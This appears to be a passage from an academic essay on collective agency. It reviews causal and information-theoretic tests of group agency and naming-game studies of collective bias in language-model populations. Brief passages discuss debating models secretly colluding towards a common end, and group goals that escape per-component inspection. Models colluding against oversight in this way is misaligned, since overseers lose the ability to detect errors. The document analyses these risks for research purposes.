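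A shared signal can imitate coordination. Suppose that three agents each guess high or low by tossing a coin, and the referee announces "too high" if at least two guess high and "too low" otherwise. In the next round, every agent guesses low after "too high" and high after "too low". The group's first error then predicts its second perfectly, so it carries 1 bit about it. Each agent's first guess matches the majority three times out of four, so it carries only 0.19 bits about the second error, and the three amounts add up to 0.57 bits. The practical criterion subtracts this sum from the 1 bit and gives a score of 0.43 bits, although no agent has taken the others into account. The synergy is real, but it comes from the referee's rule for combining the guesses.

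Riedl's agents also received a common signal every round. The practical criterion stayed positive after Riedl subtracted the behaviour of the independent programs, which is somewhat reassuring. But those programs all make the same guess, unlike the coin-tossing agents in this example. A stricter comparison would use programs that ignore one another and respond to the feedback with some random variation.

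### Synergy without agency

Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not show that a group is an agent. An exclusive-or gate has the most synergy possible for a one-bit output, but it has no goals and nothing that works like a belief. Riedl likewise warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness, since very simple systems can produce it.

Synergy also doesn't show that the group's behaviour is irreducible in any strong sense. Anyone who knows both bits and the rule can work out the exclusive-or, just as anyone who knows a committee's votes and its voting rule can work out its decision.

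Agency doesn't require synergy. Suppose three identical copies of a program control Pettit's robot by majority vote, using the same camera. Since they always agree, any one copy's vote predicts the robot's next move, and the information is entirely redundant. Riedl and Rosas would say there is no emergence here, because identical parts can't complement one another. Yet together, the copies track the fallen bottles and adjust the robot's grip as well as a single copy would, so they meet List and Pettit's definition of an agent. In Hobbes's company, if the other members' opinions are unrelated to the spokesperson's, all the information about the company's decisions is unique to the spokesperson. In a swarm of AI agents built from one model, a low synergy score could mean that the agents are acting independently or that they are acting almost as one.

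Riedl's experiment also can't show that a group acquired a goal of its own, because every agent was instructed in its prompt to help the group reach the hidden number. At most, the theory-of-mind groups organised themselves around a goal that their members already had. One could test how flexibly the groups pursue that goal by replacing an agent halfway through a game with one that always guesses 0, without telling the others. If the remaining agents made up the shortfall more reliably than independent programs with the same feedback, the group would show something closer to the purposive flexibility that Pettit requires.

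## Predicting a group by treating it as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond, bases a test for group agents on interventions. A group passes if a model that treats it as one agent with one goal correctly predicts its behavior, including when someone intervenes on its members. In an intervention, the experimenter changes one part of the system, for example by replacing an agent halfway through a guessing game, and watches how the rest responds, which a record of undisturbed games can't show.

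This test applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups. One can describe almost anything as wanting something, so the test needs a strict standard for successful prediction. Researchers first looked for such a standard for single agents.

### Tests for single agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" description specifies how the system responds to each input, while an "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what serves it best. If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, then

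$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}.$$

Suppose that the agent descriptions together give the observed moves a probability of 1 in 100, and the device descriptions give them 1 in 1,000. The probability that the system is an agent is then 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A falling stone is classed as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is more naturally described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

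MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate a score instead. For example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

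Both methods judge a system by how it behaves in the circumstances it actually meets. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a system can do the best possible thing by luck. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

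In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it heads right and 30 per cent if it heads left. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three quarters of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned this would head left.

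A thermostat considered alone fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training stops, such a program usually can't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, although retraining it would produce different behaviour.

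### Variables and the mechanisms behind them

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* adopts this emphasis on adaptation. Each variable in its models has a mechanism, the rule that sets the variable's value. For a purchasing agent, the variables might be which supplier it orders from today and whether the goods arrive on time. The mechanisms are then the agent's policy for choosing suppliers and each supplier's reliability. One can intervene on a variable, for instance by overriding today's order, or on a mechanism, by making one supplier permanently less reliable and letting the agent find out.

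An agent is a mechanism that responds rationally to the other mechanisms. Under the main notion of rationality in the paper, best response, this means always having a policy with the highest possible expected utility. Write $c$ for a complete setting of the other mechanisms, $\pi(c)$ for the policy that the system has in those circumstances and $U$ for a utility function. The system is an agent with utility $U$ if

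$$\pi(c) \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathrm{E}[U \mid \pi', c] \quad \text{for every } c.$$

A purchasing agent that wants its goods on time has to switch from supplier x to supplier y when x becomes the less reliable of the two, and switch back if x improves.

The definition allows $U$ to be constant, in which case every policy has the same expected utility and is therefore a best response. Even the rock in the pipe then counts as an agent, one that is indifferent to everything. This description makes no false predictions, but only because it rules nothing out. Jørgensen and his co-authors therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently, given the same inputs, in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Given the same inputs, the rock behaves the same in every setting, so it is at most a trivial agent.

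The extra condition excludes things that never respond, but not everything that responds pointlessly. For example, a program that copies its neighbour's policy will change whenever that policy does, yet a constant utility function still fits it. Taken literally, the definition counts this program as a non-trivial agent with no preferences. Calling something an agent is therefore informative only if we also specify a particular utility function that isn't constant. MacDermott and colleagues face a similar problem, because any system that acts predictably looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal may be to do exactly what it does. They avoid this by measuring goals over variables other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

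### One buyer in place of three

To extend the definition to groups, the paper uses causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model correctly summarises a detailed one. Suppose three purchasing agents vote honestly on whether to order from supplier x, which is cheaper, or supplier y, which is never late. The first agent accepts x if at most 10 per cent of its deliveries are late, the second if at most 20 per cent are, and the third if at most 40 per cent are. The team orders from x if at least two agents accept it, so the team behaves exactly like a single buyer who tolerates up to 20 per cent late deliveries.

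The single-buyer model must also predict the team's choices correctly when someone modifies its members. If a new prompt raises the first agent's tolerance from 10 to 15 per cent, the middle value is still 20, so the team's choices shouldn't change. If the prompt raises it to 30 per cent, the middle value becomes 30, and the team should now accept a supplier that is late a quarter of the time. The model gets both cases right, provided that we always set the single buyer's tolerance to the middle of the three.

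An abstraction needs two such translations. One, $\tau$, turns what the members do into what the group does, here by taking the majority vote. The other, $\omega$, turns a change in the members' mechanisms into a change in the group's, here by taking the middle tolerance. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$P_{\text{members}}(\tau(V) \mid y) = P_{\text{group}}(V^* \mid \omega(y)),$$

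where $V$ stands for the variables in the detailed model and $V^*$ for those in the simple one. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the members and then summarises the result, or summarises the intervention and then consults the simple model. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes. If the members could settle into several different stable patterns of behaviour, the simple model has to allow the same patterns. The abstraction is "strong" if some change to the members corresponds to every possible change in the simple model.

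The team of buyers is an agent on this account, and its goal follows entirely from its members' tolerances and the voting rule. The test requires an explanation in terms of the members and does not compete with one, because $\omega$ specifies how the group's goal depends on them.

### An actor and a critic

The paper's first application is a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to pick the action that the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to make its score for the chosen action match the reward that follows, so neither part tries to obtain reward.

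Suppose that action 1 leads to a good state 20 per cent of the time and action 2 does so 70 per cent of the time. The good state brings a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.9, and the bad state with a probability of 0.1. An accurate critic then gives these scores:

$$Q(1) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26,$$
$$Q(2) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66.$$

The actor picks action 2, as would a single agent that wanted reward. If a researcher swaps the rewards of the two states, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 1, as that agent also would. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that this match holds for all probabilities in the model. The pair meets the definition of a reward maximiser, and the abstraction is strong.

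In the original example, action 1 serves the critic's own goal better, because rewards are easier to predict after action 1 (expected squared error of about 0.19) than after action 2 (about 0.22). There is no Pareto violation, though, because the actor prefers action 2.

The result solves a puzzle about incentives. Kenton and colleagues report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had questioned a standard method of reading a system's incentives off a causal diagram. If one draws the critic as the only agent, the method implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although it is plainly built to do so. They suggested that one could also draw the whole system as a single agent, and the method then gives the expected answer. The abstraction proof explains why this is legitimate. It also gives a small, exact example of the safety worry behind research on group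 agents, because a developer who examined each part's goals separately would not find the goal of obtaining reward.

The proof works only if the critic scores both actions correctly, including the one the actor doesn't take. The critic's goal doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the chosen action. Suppose the critic wrongly scores action 2 at 0.1. The actor then always takes action 1, which the critic scores correctly, so neither part can better meet its own goal by changing. The pair's expected reward is 0.26, when it could be 0.66. Real systems reduce this risk by sometimes trying actions the critic scores low.

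The single-agent model also leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what happens when someone tampers with the critic. If a researcher reversed the critic's scores, the actor would start to choose the worse action. Even if a model is valid for the interventions it covers, it can be useless for others that are equally important.

### When members never adapt

The paper also proves that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. Suppose that:

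- the model that treats the group as one agent is a strong abstraction;
- translating the information available to the group's decision loses nothing, so that different inputs to the members remain different inputs to the group;
- the mechanisms behind the members' decisions are fixed, so that no member's policy ever changes in response to anything else in the model.

Then the group isn't a non-trivial agent in that model. Because the abstraction is strong, any two circumstances the group might face correspond to two circumstances its members might face. The members have the same policies in both, so the group responds to the same inputs in the same way in both. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently to the same inputs in at least two circumstances.

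The second assumption prevents a misleading summary from making a group look like an agent. For example, suppose every robot in a group always stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but the group model records only whether a light is on. If an engineer changes the light from mostly red to mostly green, the group appears to change its response to "light on" from mostly stopping to mostly going. No robot's policy has changed, and the apparent adaptation would disappear if the model recorded the light's colour.

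A fixed policy can still be clever. An ant might follow the same rules all its life, and those rules might still let the colony find a way around a flooded path. Pettit counts ant colonies as agents because of this flexibility. But if we model the ants' rules as fixed mechanisms and the flood as an input, the proposition implies that the colony is at most a trivial agent. We could follow Kenton and colleagues and include the process that created the ants, since natural selection would have produced different rules in a different environment. The agent would then be the colony together with its evolutionary history, which isn't what Pettit had in mind.

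Language models raise the same difficulty. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but their approach changes after they receive a message or an error report. A researcher can describe this either as a change of policy or as a fixed policy applied to new input, and the proposition applies only to the second description. The lack of retraining therefore doesn't show that a group of models can't be an agent.

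### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The other application in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country decides by vote how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\, q_c - b_{ci}\, q_c^2 - d_{ci}\, Q^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the total for all five. The first two terms say that citizens benefit from their country's pollution up to a point, and the third says that they suffer from everyone's. The interventions lower citizens' values of $a_{ci}$ by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

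The simple model treats each country as one agent whose utility has the same form, with the parameters $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. Such a country pollutes until a little more would no longer benefit it, given what the others do:

$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}.$$

Two numbers are therefore enough to describe a country. The first, $\alpha_c$, reflects how much it wants to pollute, and the second, $\delta_c$, reflects how far it cuts back when the world total rises. The paper keeps $\delta_c$ fixed and uses a neural network as $\omega$, translating changes in the citizens' preferences into values of $\alpha_c$. It trains the network on 1,000 sets of interventions and tests how well it predicts the results of 500 new ones.

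Jørgensen and his co-authors tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their full utility functions, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. In the usual version, citizens whose reports change the outcome pay for the loss this causes to others. Suppose one citizen values option A 10 euros more than option B, and two others value B more than A, by 3 and 4 euros. A wins, and the first citizen pays 7 euros. If the first citizen valued A only 5 euros more than B, they could still win by exaggerating, but they would pay 7 euros for something worth 5 to them.

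Under median voting, each citizen names a preferred level and the country adopts the middle one. Under the random dictator rule, the country adopts the level preferred by one citizen chosen at random.

The paper compares the model's errors with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the interventions, or their average in the case of the random dictator. The errors below are mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

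| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Second error as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 5% |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 11% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 109% |

To give a sense of scale, typical values of the citizens' parameters imply total pollution of about 8 before the interventions.

The model was certain to succeed with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function. The country therefore has the utility function that the model assumes, and the small remaining error comes from the network. The success with median voting is more interesting because no such property guarantees it. A country with this rule behaves like its middle citizen, much as the team of buyers behaved like its middle member. But the interventions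 can change who the middle citizen is, and the new one may react differently to world pollution. The model doesn't account for this because it keeps $\delta_c$ fixed, which probably explains part of its larger error.

Under the random dictator rule, a country has a clear goal in each decision, but the goal changes from one decision to the next. The model cannot predict which citizen will be drawn. Even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules, so the random draw affects the results much more than the interventions do. The poor result therefore shows that a single stable goal doesn't describe these countries, not that dictatorship prevents agency. If the dictator were the same every time, each country would be exactly as predictable as that one citizen, like Hobbes's company with its single spokesperson. A richer model, in which each country draws its tastes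 at random before every decision, could also match the overall pattern of results.

### Where prediction and unanimity disagree

In the simulation, this test and the Pareto test can disagree in either direction. A country that uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, so, given what the other countries do, it never chooses a level of pollution when all its citizens would prefer another. A search for Pareto violations would therefore find none, yet treating the country as one agent predicts its behaviour almost perfectly.

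A random dictator's choice is always somebody's favourite, so the citizens never unanimously oppose it either. But the agent model fails for this country, whose goal changes with every draw. The unanimity condition can't distinguish it from a country with a stable goal, because both pass.

The world as a whole shows the reverse. Suppose each of the five countries has 200 identical citizens with typical parameters. Each country then pollutes at a level of 1.67, and each citizen's utility is −0.69. If every country cut its pollution to 0.45, each citizen's utility would rise to 0.11. All 1,000 citizens would prefer the cut, but no country makes it alone. The five countries produce a Pareto violation for the same reason as the two agents that flood a shared server. Nothing in the model suggests that the five form a single agent that prefers high pollution.

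### How members reason about one another

Whether a group counts as an agent also depends on which notion of rationality its members follow. An appendix to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* shows this with two agents that have the same goal. Let them be two coding agents, each of which must choose a file format, with this shared utility:

| | Agent 2: old format | Agent 2: new format |
|---|---|---|
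| **Agent 1: old format** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: new format** | 0 | 2 |

If both agents use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so under best response they may keep using it. They may also settle on the new format. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new one. Best response therefore allows an outcome that the single-agent model doesn't, so the pair isn't a group agent, even though its members want exactly the same thing.

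Now suppose that each agent chooses as if it moved first and the other would adapt. Both then pick the new format, so the Pareto violation in their old-format outcome disappears at the same point that the single-agent model becomes valid.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents has the opposite problem. It groups decisions by goal, so it merges a person and a robot assistant with a shared goal into one agent. They consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. Abstraction is more selective, because it treats members with a shared goal as one agent only if they also coordinate on the best way to reach it. Before predicting that copies of a language model with the same instructions will act as one, one would therefore have to find out how each copy reasons about the others.

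### How much work the translation does

The paper puts almost no restrictions on the translation from members to group, and holds that any further limits should depend on the context. This freedom weakens the simulation as evidence. Rearranging the formula for a country's pollution gives

$$\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q).$$

So for any pollution levels, some choice of $\alpha_c$ makes the model fit perfectly. The network receives the changes to all 1,000 citizens and returns an $\alpha_c$ for each country, so it could learn to predict pollution directly and express its answer as a set of preferences. A low error shows that the results of the votes can be predicted from the interventions, but not that they are predictable because the model treats each country as having a goal.

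The case for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is stronger because one can calculate the correct preferences and check the estimates against them, whereas median voting has no correct values to check against. The estimates of $\delta_c$ were exact to three decimal places, and those of $\alpha_c$ were off by 0.025 to 0.107, on values that typically range from about 5 to 20.

A better baseline would be a network of the same size that predicts pollution without using goals. If the agent model needed fewer examples than this network, or did better on kinds of intervention that neither had seen, that would suggest that modelling goals helps prediction. Another option is to let $\alpha_c$ depend only on the country's own citizens. Changing the preferences of people elsewhere would then not change the country's goal, and the model would have to predict the country's reaction from that goal alone. This is closer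 to what people mean when they ask how one country would respond to another's new policy.

The simulation is also a toy model, as the paper acknowledges. Its designers chose the citizens' utility functions, gave the countries functions of the same form, and assumed that votes settle into an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own vote. The simulation shows that the method can work when a suitable goal exists, but not how often groups not designed this way have one.

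### Applying the test to language models

An appendix proposes several uses for groups of language models but tests none of them. One is for debate, a safety technique in which two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. Debate fails if the models secretly work towards a common end, and the paper suggests that its proposition about fixed mechanisms could help rule this out. That seems optimistic for debaters that read and answer each other's arguments, since they are likely to adapt.

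The more general proposal is to look for a goal that predicts what a network of models does. With three purchasing agents, a researcher could vary their prompts, fit a team goal to some of the results and use it to predict the rest. The prediction would have to be more accurate than one based on each agent's separate behaviour. The method would also have to work for groups that never reach equilibrium. The paper models groups at equilibrium, but programs that learn from one another can cycle through strategies, each changing its own in response to the last change.

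Studies of single models have also begun to examine internal states as well as behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent that moves around a grid towards a goal. The agent's behaviour varied with the difficulty of the task and stayed much the same under irrelevant changes to the grid, as one would expect if it were pursuing the goal. However, objects that only looked like goals sometimes distracted it. The model's internal states also contained a map with its own location and the goal's.

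The corresponding step for groups would be to look for whatever stores the group's goal and its picture of the situation, such as a shared plan or a file of past decisions. In philosophy, *Explaining Collective Agency* likewise argues against ignoring the inner workings of collective agents. Groups of language models are unusually easy to inspect, because researchers can often read the messages between members. Researchers could also delete the group's shared file, as suggested earlier for testing whether a group monitors its own commitments. This would help to distinguish a goal that guides the group from one that merely fits its past choices.

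## Language-model populations whose shared choice departs from individual bias

Some of the clearest evidence that a group of language models can choose differently from its members comes from the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise without a leader, a vote or a common plan. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, including both players' words and the points scored.

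Each agent is told to maximise its own points and isn't told that it belongs to a population. Agents earn points only by matching their partners, so none has an incentive to bring about general agreement. Populations usually reach agreement anyway, because an agent that often hears a word starts to use it, which makes others hear it more often.

### Conventions without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, in populations each made up of 24 copies of one model. With ten letters to choose from, all four models reached a shared convention, and all but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged.

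Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, though equally good letters should win about equally often. Individual bias, an agent's tendency to choose certain letters before any interaction, sometimes explains this. When the agents could use the whole alphabet, populations settled on "A", which single agents overwhelmingly chose first. With the ten letters, however, the first choices of Claude and Llama 2 showed no significant bias, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others.

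Flint Ashery and colleagues then reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference in 5,000 to 10,000 first choices, but all four had a collective bias, meaning that interacting populations of each model tended to settle on one particular letter.

The responses of a single Llama 3.1 agent show how this can happen. The agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time with an empty memory, an average of 48.7 per cent after one interaction, and an average of 56.3 per cent after two. In the table below, W stands for either letter and V for the other. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figures in both columns.

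| What happened in the first two interactions | Chance of choosing W next if W is M | Chance of choosing W next if W is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent said W and partner V, then agent said V and partner W | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Agent said V and partner W, then both said W | 100% | 99.6% |
| Both said V, then agent said V and partner W | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Both said W twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M does better in every row, and its advantage is by far the largest in the first, where the agent has failed twice and the evidence is balanced. The single agent therefore had the bias all along in its responses to particular histories, which a test with an empty memory can't reveal.

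A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small bias in the first choices. Llama 3.1's lean of 0.8 percentage points towards M might be real, but it is small compared with random variation. In a group of 24, chance alone typically shifts the share of first choices by about 10 percentage points.

Barrie and Törnberg raised a different objection, that such behaviour can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces material from its training. Flint Ashery's team accepts in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination is an important problem but maintains that its main results stand. The team had also tried other prompts and used random six-character strings as names, and the populations still favoured some names over others. Leakage might explain why the agents copy their partners so readily, but it is harder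 to see how it could explain why a population settles on one random string rather than another.

### Amplified, induced and overturned bias

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, compared individual and collective bias for eleven pairs of words that are sensitive to stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". They measured individual bias as the probability that an agent with an empty memory chooses each word. To measure collective bias, they ran each population 1,000 times and counted how many runs ended in agreement on each word.

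Because querying a language model at every step would have been too expensive, Flint and colleagues recorded in a table the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. The simulated agents then drew their choices from this table. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories, counting the empty one.

They found three patterns, illustrated here by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1:

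- **Amplification.** Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations chose "Mexican" even more often.
- **Induction.** Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

The four models differed considerably in populations of 24:

| Model | First choices of single agents | Choices of populations |
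|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to neutral | Mild bias |
| QwQ-32B | Close to neutral | Anything from weak to strong bias, depending on the words |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Varied from pair to pair | Almost always the same word |
| Phi-4 | Varied from pair to pair | Closest to a simple model with fixed individual biases, but far from it for five pairs |

Similar individual tendencies could also lead to opposite conventions. Single agents of all four models responded almost identically to "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations chose "his".

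The outcome also depends on population size. In a small group, a word that happens to be popular at the start can take over before the agents' responses to one another have much effect, so the result tends to follow individual bias. In larger groups, these chance early leads average out, and above some size every run that reaches agreement ends in the same word. Two agents were enough for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", while QwQ required about 10,000 with "Black" and "White".

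The reversal from "straight" to "gay" in Llama populations appeared only with six or more agents. A developer who tested one agent and then a group of four would have predicted the wrong convention for a group of 24.

### Why a reversal is not a Pareto violation

Bias reversal doesn't establish a Pareto violation, even though it looks a lot like a group acting against its members. Every agent in a Llama population is a copy of the same model, which leans towards "straight", and the population settles on "gay". But a Pareto violation requires every member to prefer one outcome to the other, and an agent's first choice in this game doesn't express such a preference.

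An agent earns 100 points for a match, whichever word the pair chooses. If it cares only about points, as the prompt instructs, it is indifferent between a population that agrees on "straight" and one that agrees on "gay". Its first choice is a guess about what its partner will choose, or perhaps just a habit. Similarly, someone who has agreed to meet a friend in a city, but forgot to arrange a place, may go to the station first without caring where they meet.

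Each agent's lean towards x is also only a probability. If each of 24 agents has a 60 per cent chance of choosing x first, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 200,000, so even their first choices are almost never unanimous.

Pareto indifference, the condition in Harsanyi's theorem, fits this case better because it applies where all the members are indifferent. A large population that ends in "gay" every time doesn't look indifferent, so if the result counts as the group's preference, that preference isn't a function of the members' points. Something else determines it, as with the two trading programs that kept settling on the deal that used more electricity. Here we know that it is the way the model responds to different memories.

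An experiment could test for a genuine Pareto violation by awarding agents 100 points for a match on x and only 80 for a match on y. If the population still settled on y, every agent would do better under x. Social dilemmas already have one outcome that is better for everyone than another. In Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, language models wrote strategies for such games, and simulated users copied the more successful ones. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total rewards were low. Like the case of the two agents that flood a shared server, this result can be explained without a group agent.

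### Deriving the convention from single agents

A population can go against its members' initial bias even when its behaviour follows exactly from how they respond to one another. In each round of a simplified game that shows this, every agent hears the words of three others chosen at random and then says x or y. It follows the majority, except that when exactly two of the three said x, it says y with a probability of 20 per cent.

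Let $p$ be the share of agents that say x in one round. In a very large population, the share in the next round is

$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \times 0.8.$$

The first term is the chance of hearing x three times. The second is the chance of hearing it exactly twice, multiplied by the 80 per cent chance of following that majority.

If each agent has a 60 per cent chance of saying x at the start, the share saying x falls from 60 to 56, 51, 44, 34, 22, 10 and then 2 per cent. The population settles on y, against the initial bias of every agent. If the share had started at 75 per cent, it would have risen towards 100. The dividing line is five sevenths, or about 71 per cent, where the share stays the same from one round to the next.

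Population size also affects the outcome in this example. In a group of 24 agents with the same 60 per cent bias, about one run in ten starts above the dividing line by chance and is likely to end in x. With 1,000 agents, this practically never happens.

Physicists call this a mean-field calculation, because each agent responds to the average state of the population. Flint and colleagues do the same with all 1,365 memories. Write $s_c$ for the share of agents with memory $c$, and $T_{ab \to c}$ for the probability that an agent with memory $a$ has memory $c$ after meeting an agent with memory $b$. The share then changes at the rate

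$$\frac{ds_c}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} s_a\, s_b\, T_{ab \to c} - s_c.$$

The sum counts agents that arrive at memory $c$, and the last term counts those that leave it. Solving the equations predicts which word a large population will adopt. For most models and word pairs, either only the winning convention is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance, or both are stable and the starting point determines which one wins. Large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more" because, according to the calculation, neither convention is stable.

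The simulated agents consist only of tables of single-agent responses, so the simulation results were bound to follow from those responses. Comparing the tables with live language models is a more informative check. Flint and colleagues did this for 64 memories, using one model and word pair, and found significant differences in four, about as many as chance would produce. In three cases they also ran live-model populations of various sizes, and the results closely matched the simulations, although each point rests on only 20 to 50 live runs.

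Flint Ashery and colleagues write that collective bias is not easily deducible from isolated agents. This is true if one knows only each agent's first choice, but not if one also knows how each agent responds to every history it might encounter and how agents are paired.

Some Llama 3.1 populations that began in complete agreement on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any outside push. This behaviour is more robust than that of the committee that reached y under only one agenda, but it doesn't show that the population wants the stronger letter, since a marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side. The population doesn't adjust its means to reach the letter, as Pettit's robot adjusts its grip, and the response table predicts the switch without reference to a goal.

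### When it matters who meets whom

The mean-field calculation assumes that any agent can meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same response tables but placed the agents on networks, where each could interact only with its contacts. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

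Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents who could all meet, "she" beat "he" in every run. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won 95 per cent of runs, and with 100,000 agents it won all of them. The winner between "tall" and "short" changed in the same way. The agents' responses were identical in both arrangements, so these are actual cases in which changing the connections between the same agents changed the group's choice.

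Fixed contacts can even determine whether a convention forms. Large Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but they always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the contacts before every interaction, the agreement disappeared again. Agents that meet repeatedly develop related memories, which a calculation based on population averages leaves out. The result still follows from the agents' responses and the network, but finding it requires simulating the network.

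Both studies assume that an agent responds the same way however many contacts it has. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this assumption with a different task. Each of 1,000 agents running the small model Mistral 7B decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. An agent that declined could reconsider when more of its contacts shared the post.

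Baumann and Starnini first questioned single agents. For each number of contacts $k$ and each number of sharers among them $m$, they asked the model 200 times and recorded how often it agreed to share, which they write as $f(m,k)$. An agent that ends up with $m$ sharing contacts has had $m$ chances to say yes, so the probability that it has shared is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m} \bigl(1 - f(m',k)\bigr).$$

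For example, if the chances at the first, second and third exposure are 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the total chance is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 64 per cent.

The number of contacts strongly affected whether an agent shared a post, even when the proportion of sharers among them was the same. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time, while an agent with 20 sharers among 100 contacts shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

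With these measurements, Baumann and Starnini predicted how far each post would spread on three kinds of network, and how many initial sharers it would need to reach most of the population. The predictions closely matched simulations with live agents, except that one post, and to a lesser extent another, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Predictions that used an average response for all agents, regardless of their number of contacts, often failed. They overestimated the spread of three of the four posts. They underestimated the spread of the fourth, "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", by up to half the population on a sparse network. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shared this post 82 per cent of the time, whereas the average response implied 45 per cent. No standard correction would fix both kinds of error, because the direction of the error depends on the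 post.

The success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The measured responses therefore describe them completely, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Baumann and Starnini used one model, one prompt and four posts, on artificial networks with few closed circles of contacts. Even this simple case took about two million queries per post, and agents with long memories or different personas would need many more measurements.

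The study does answer the complaint that anyone explaining a group's behavior by facts about its members can always find a suitable fact afterwards. The interviews about the accounting board explained decisions that had already happened. Baumann and Starnini measured single agents' responses separately and used them to predict what populations would do, and some of the predictions could have failed. When agents exchange long messages, nobody can list every possible history, so it may be possible in principle but not in practice to derive the population's behavior from its members' responses.

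### Attitudes before and after interaction

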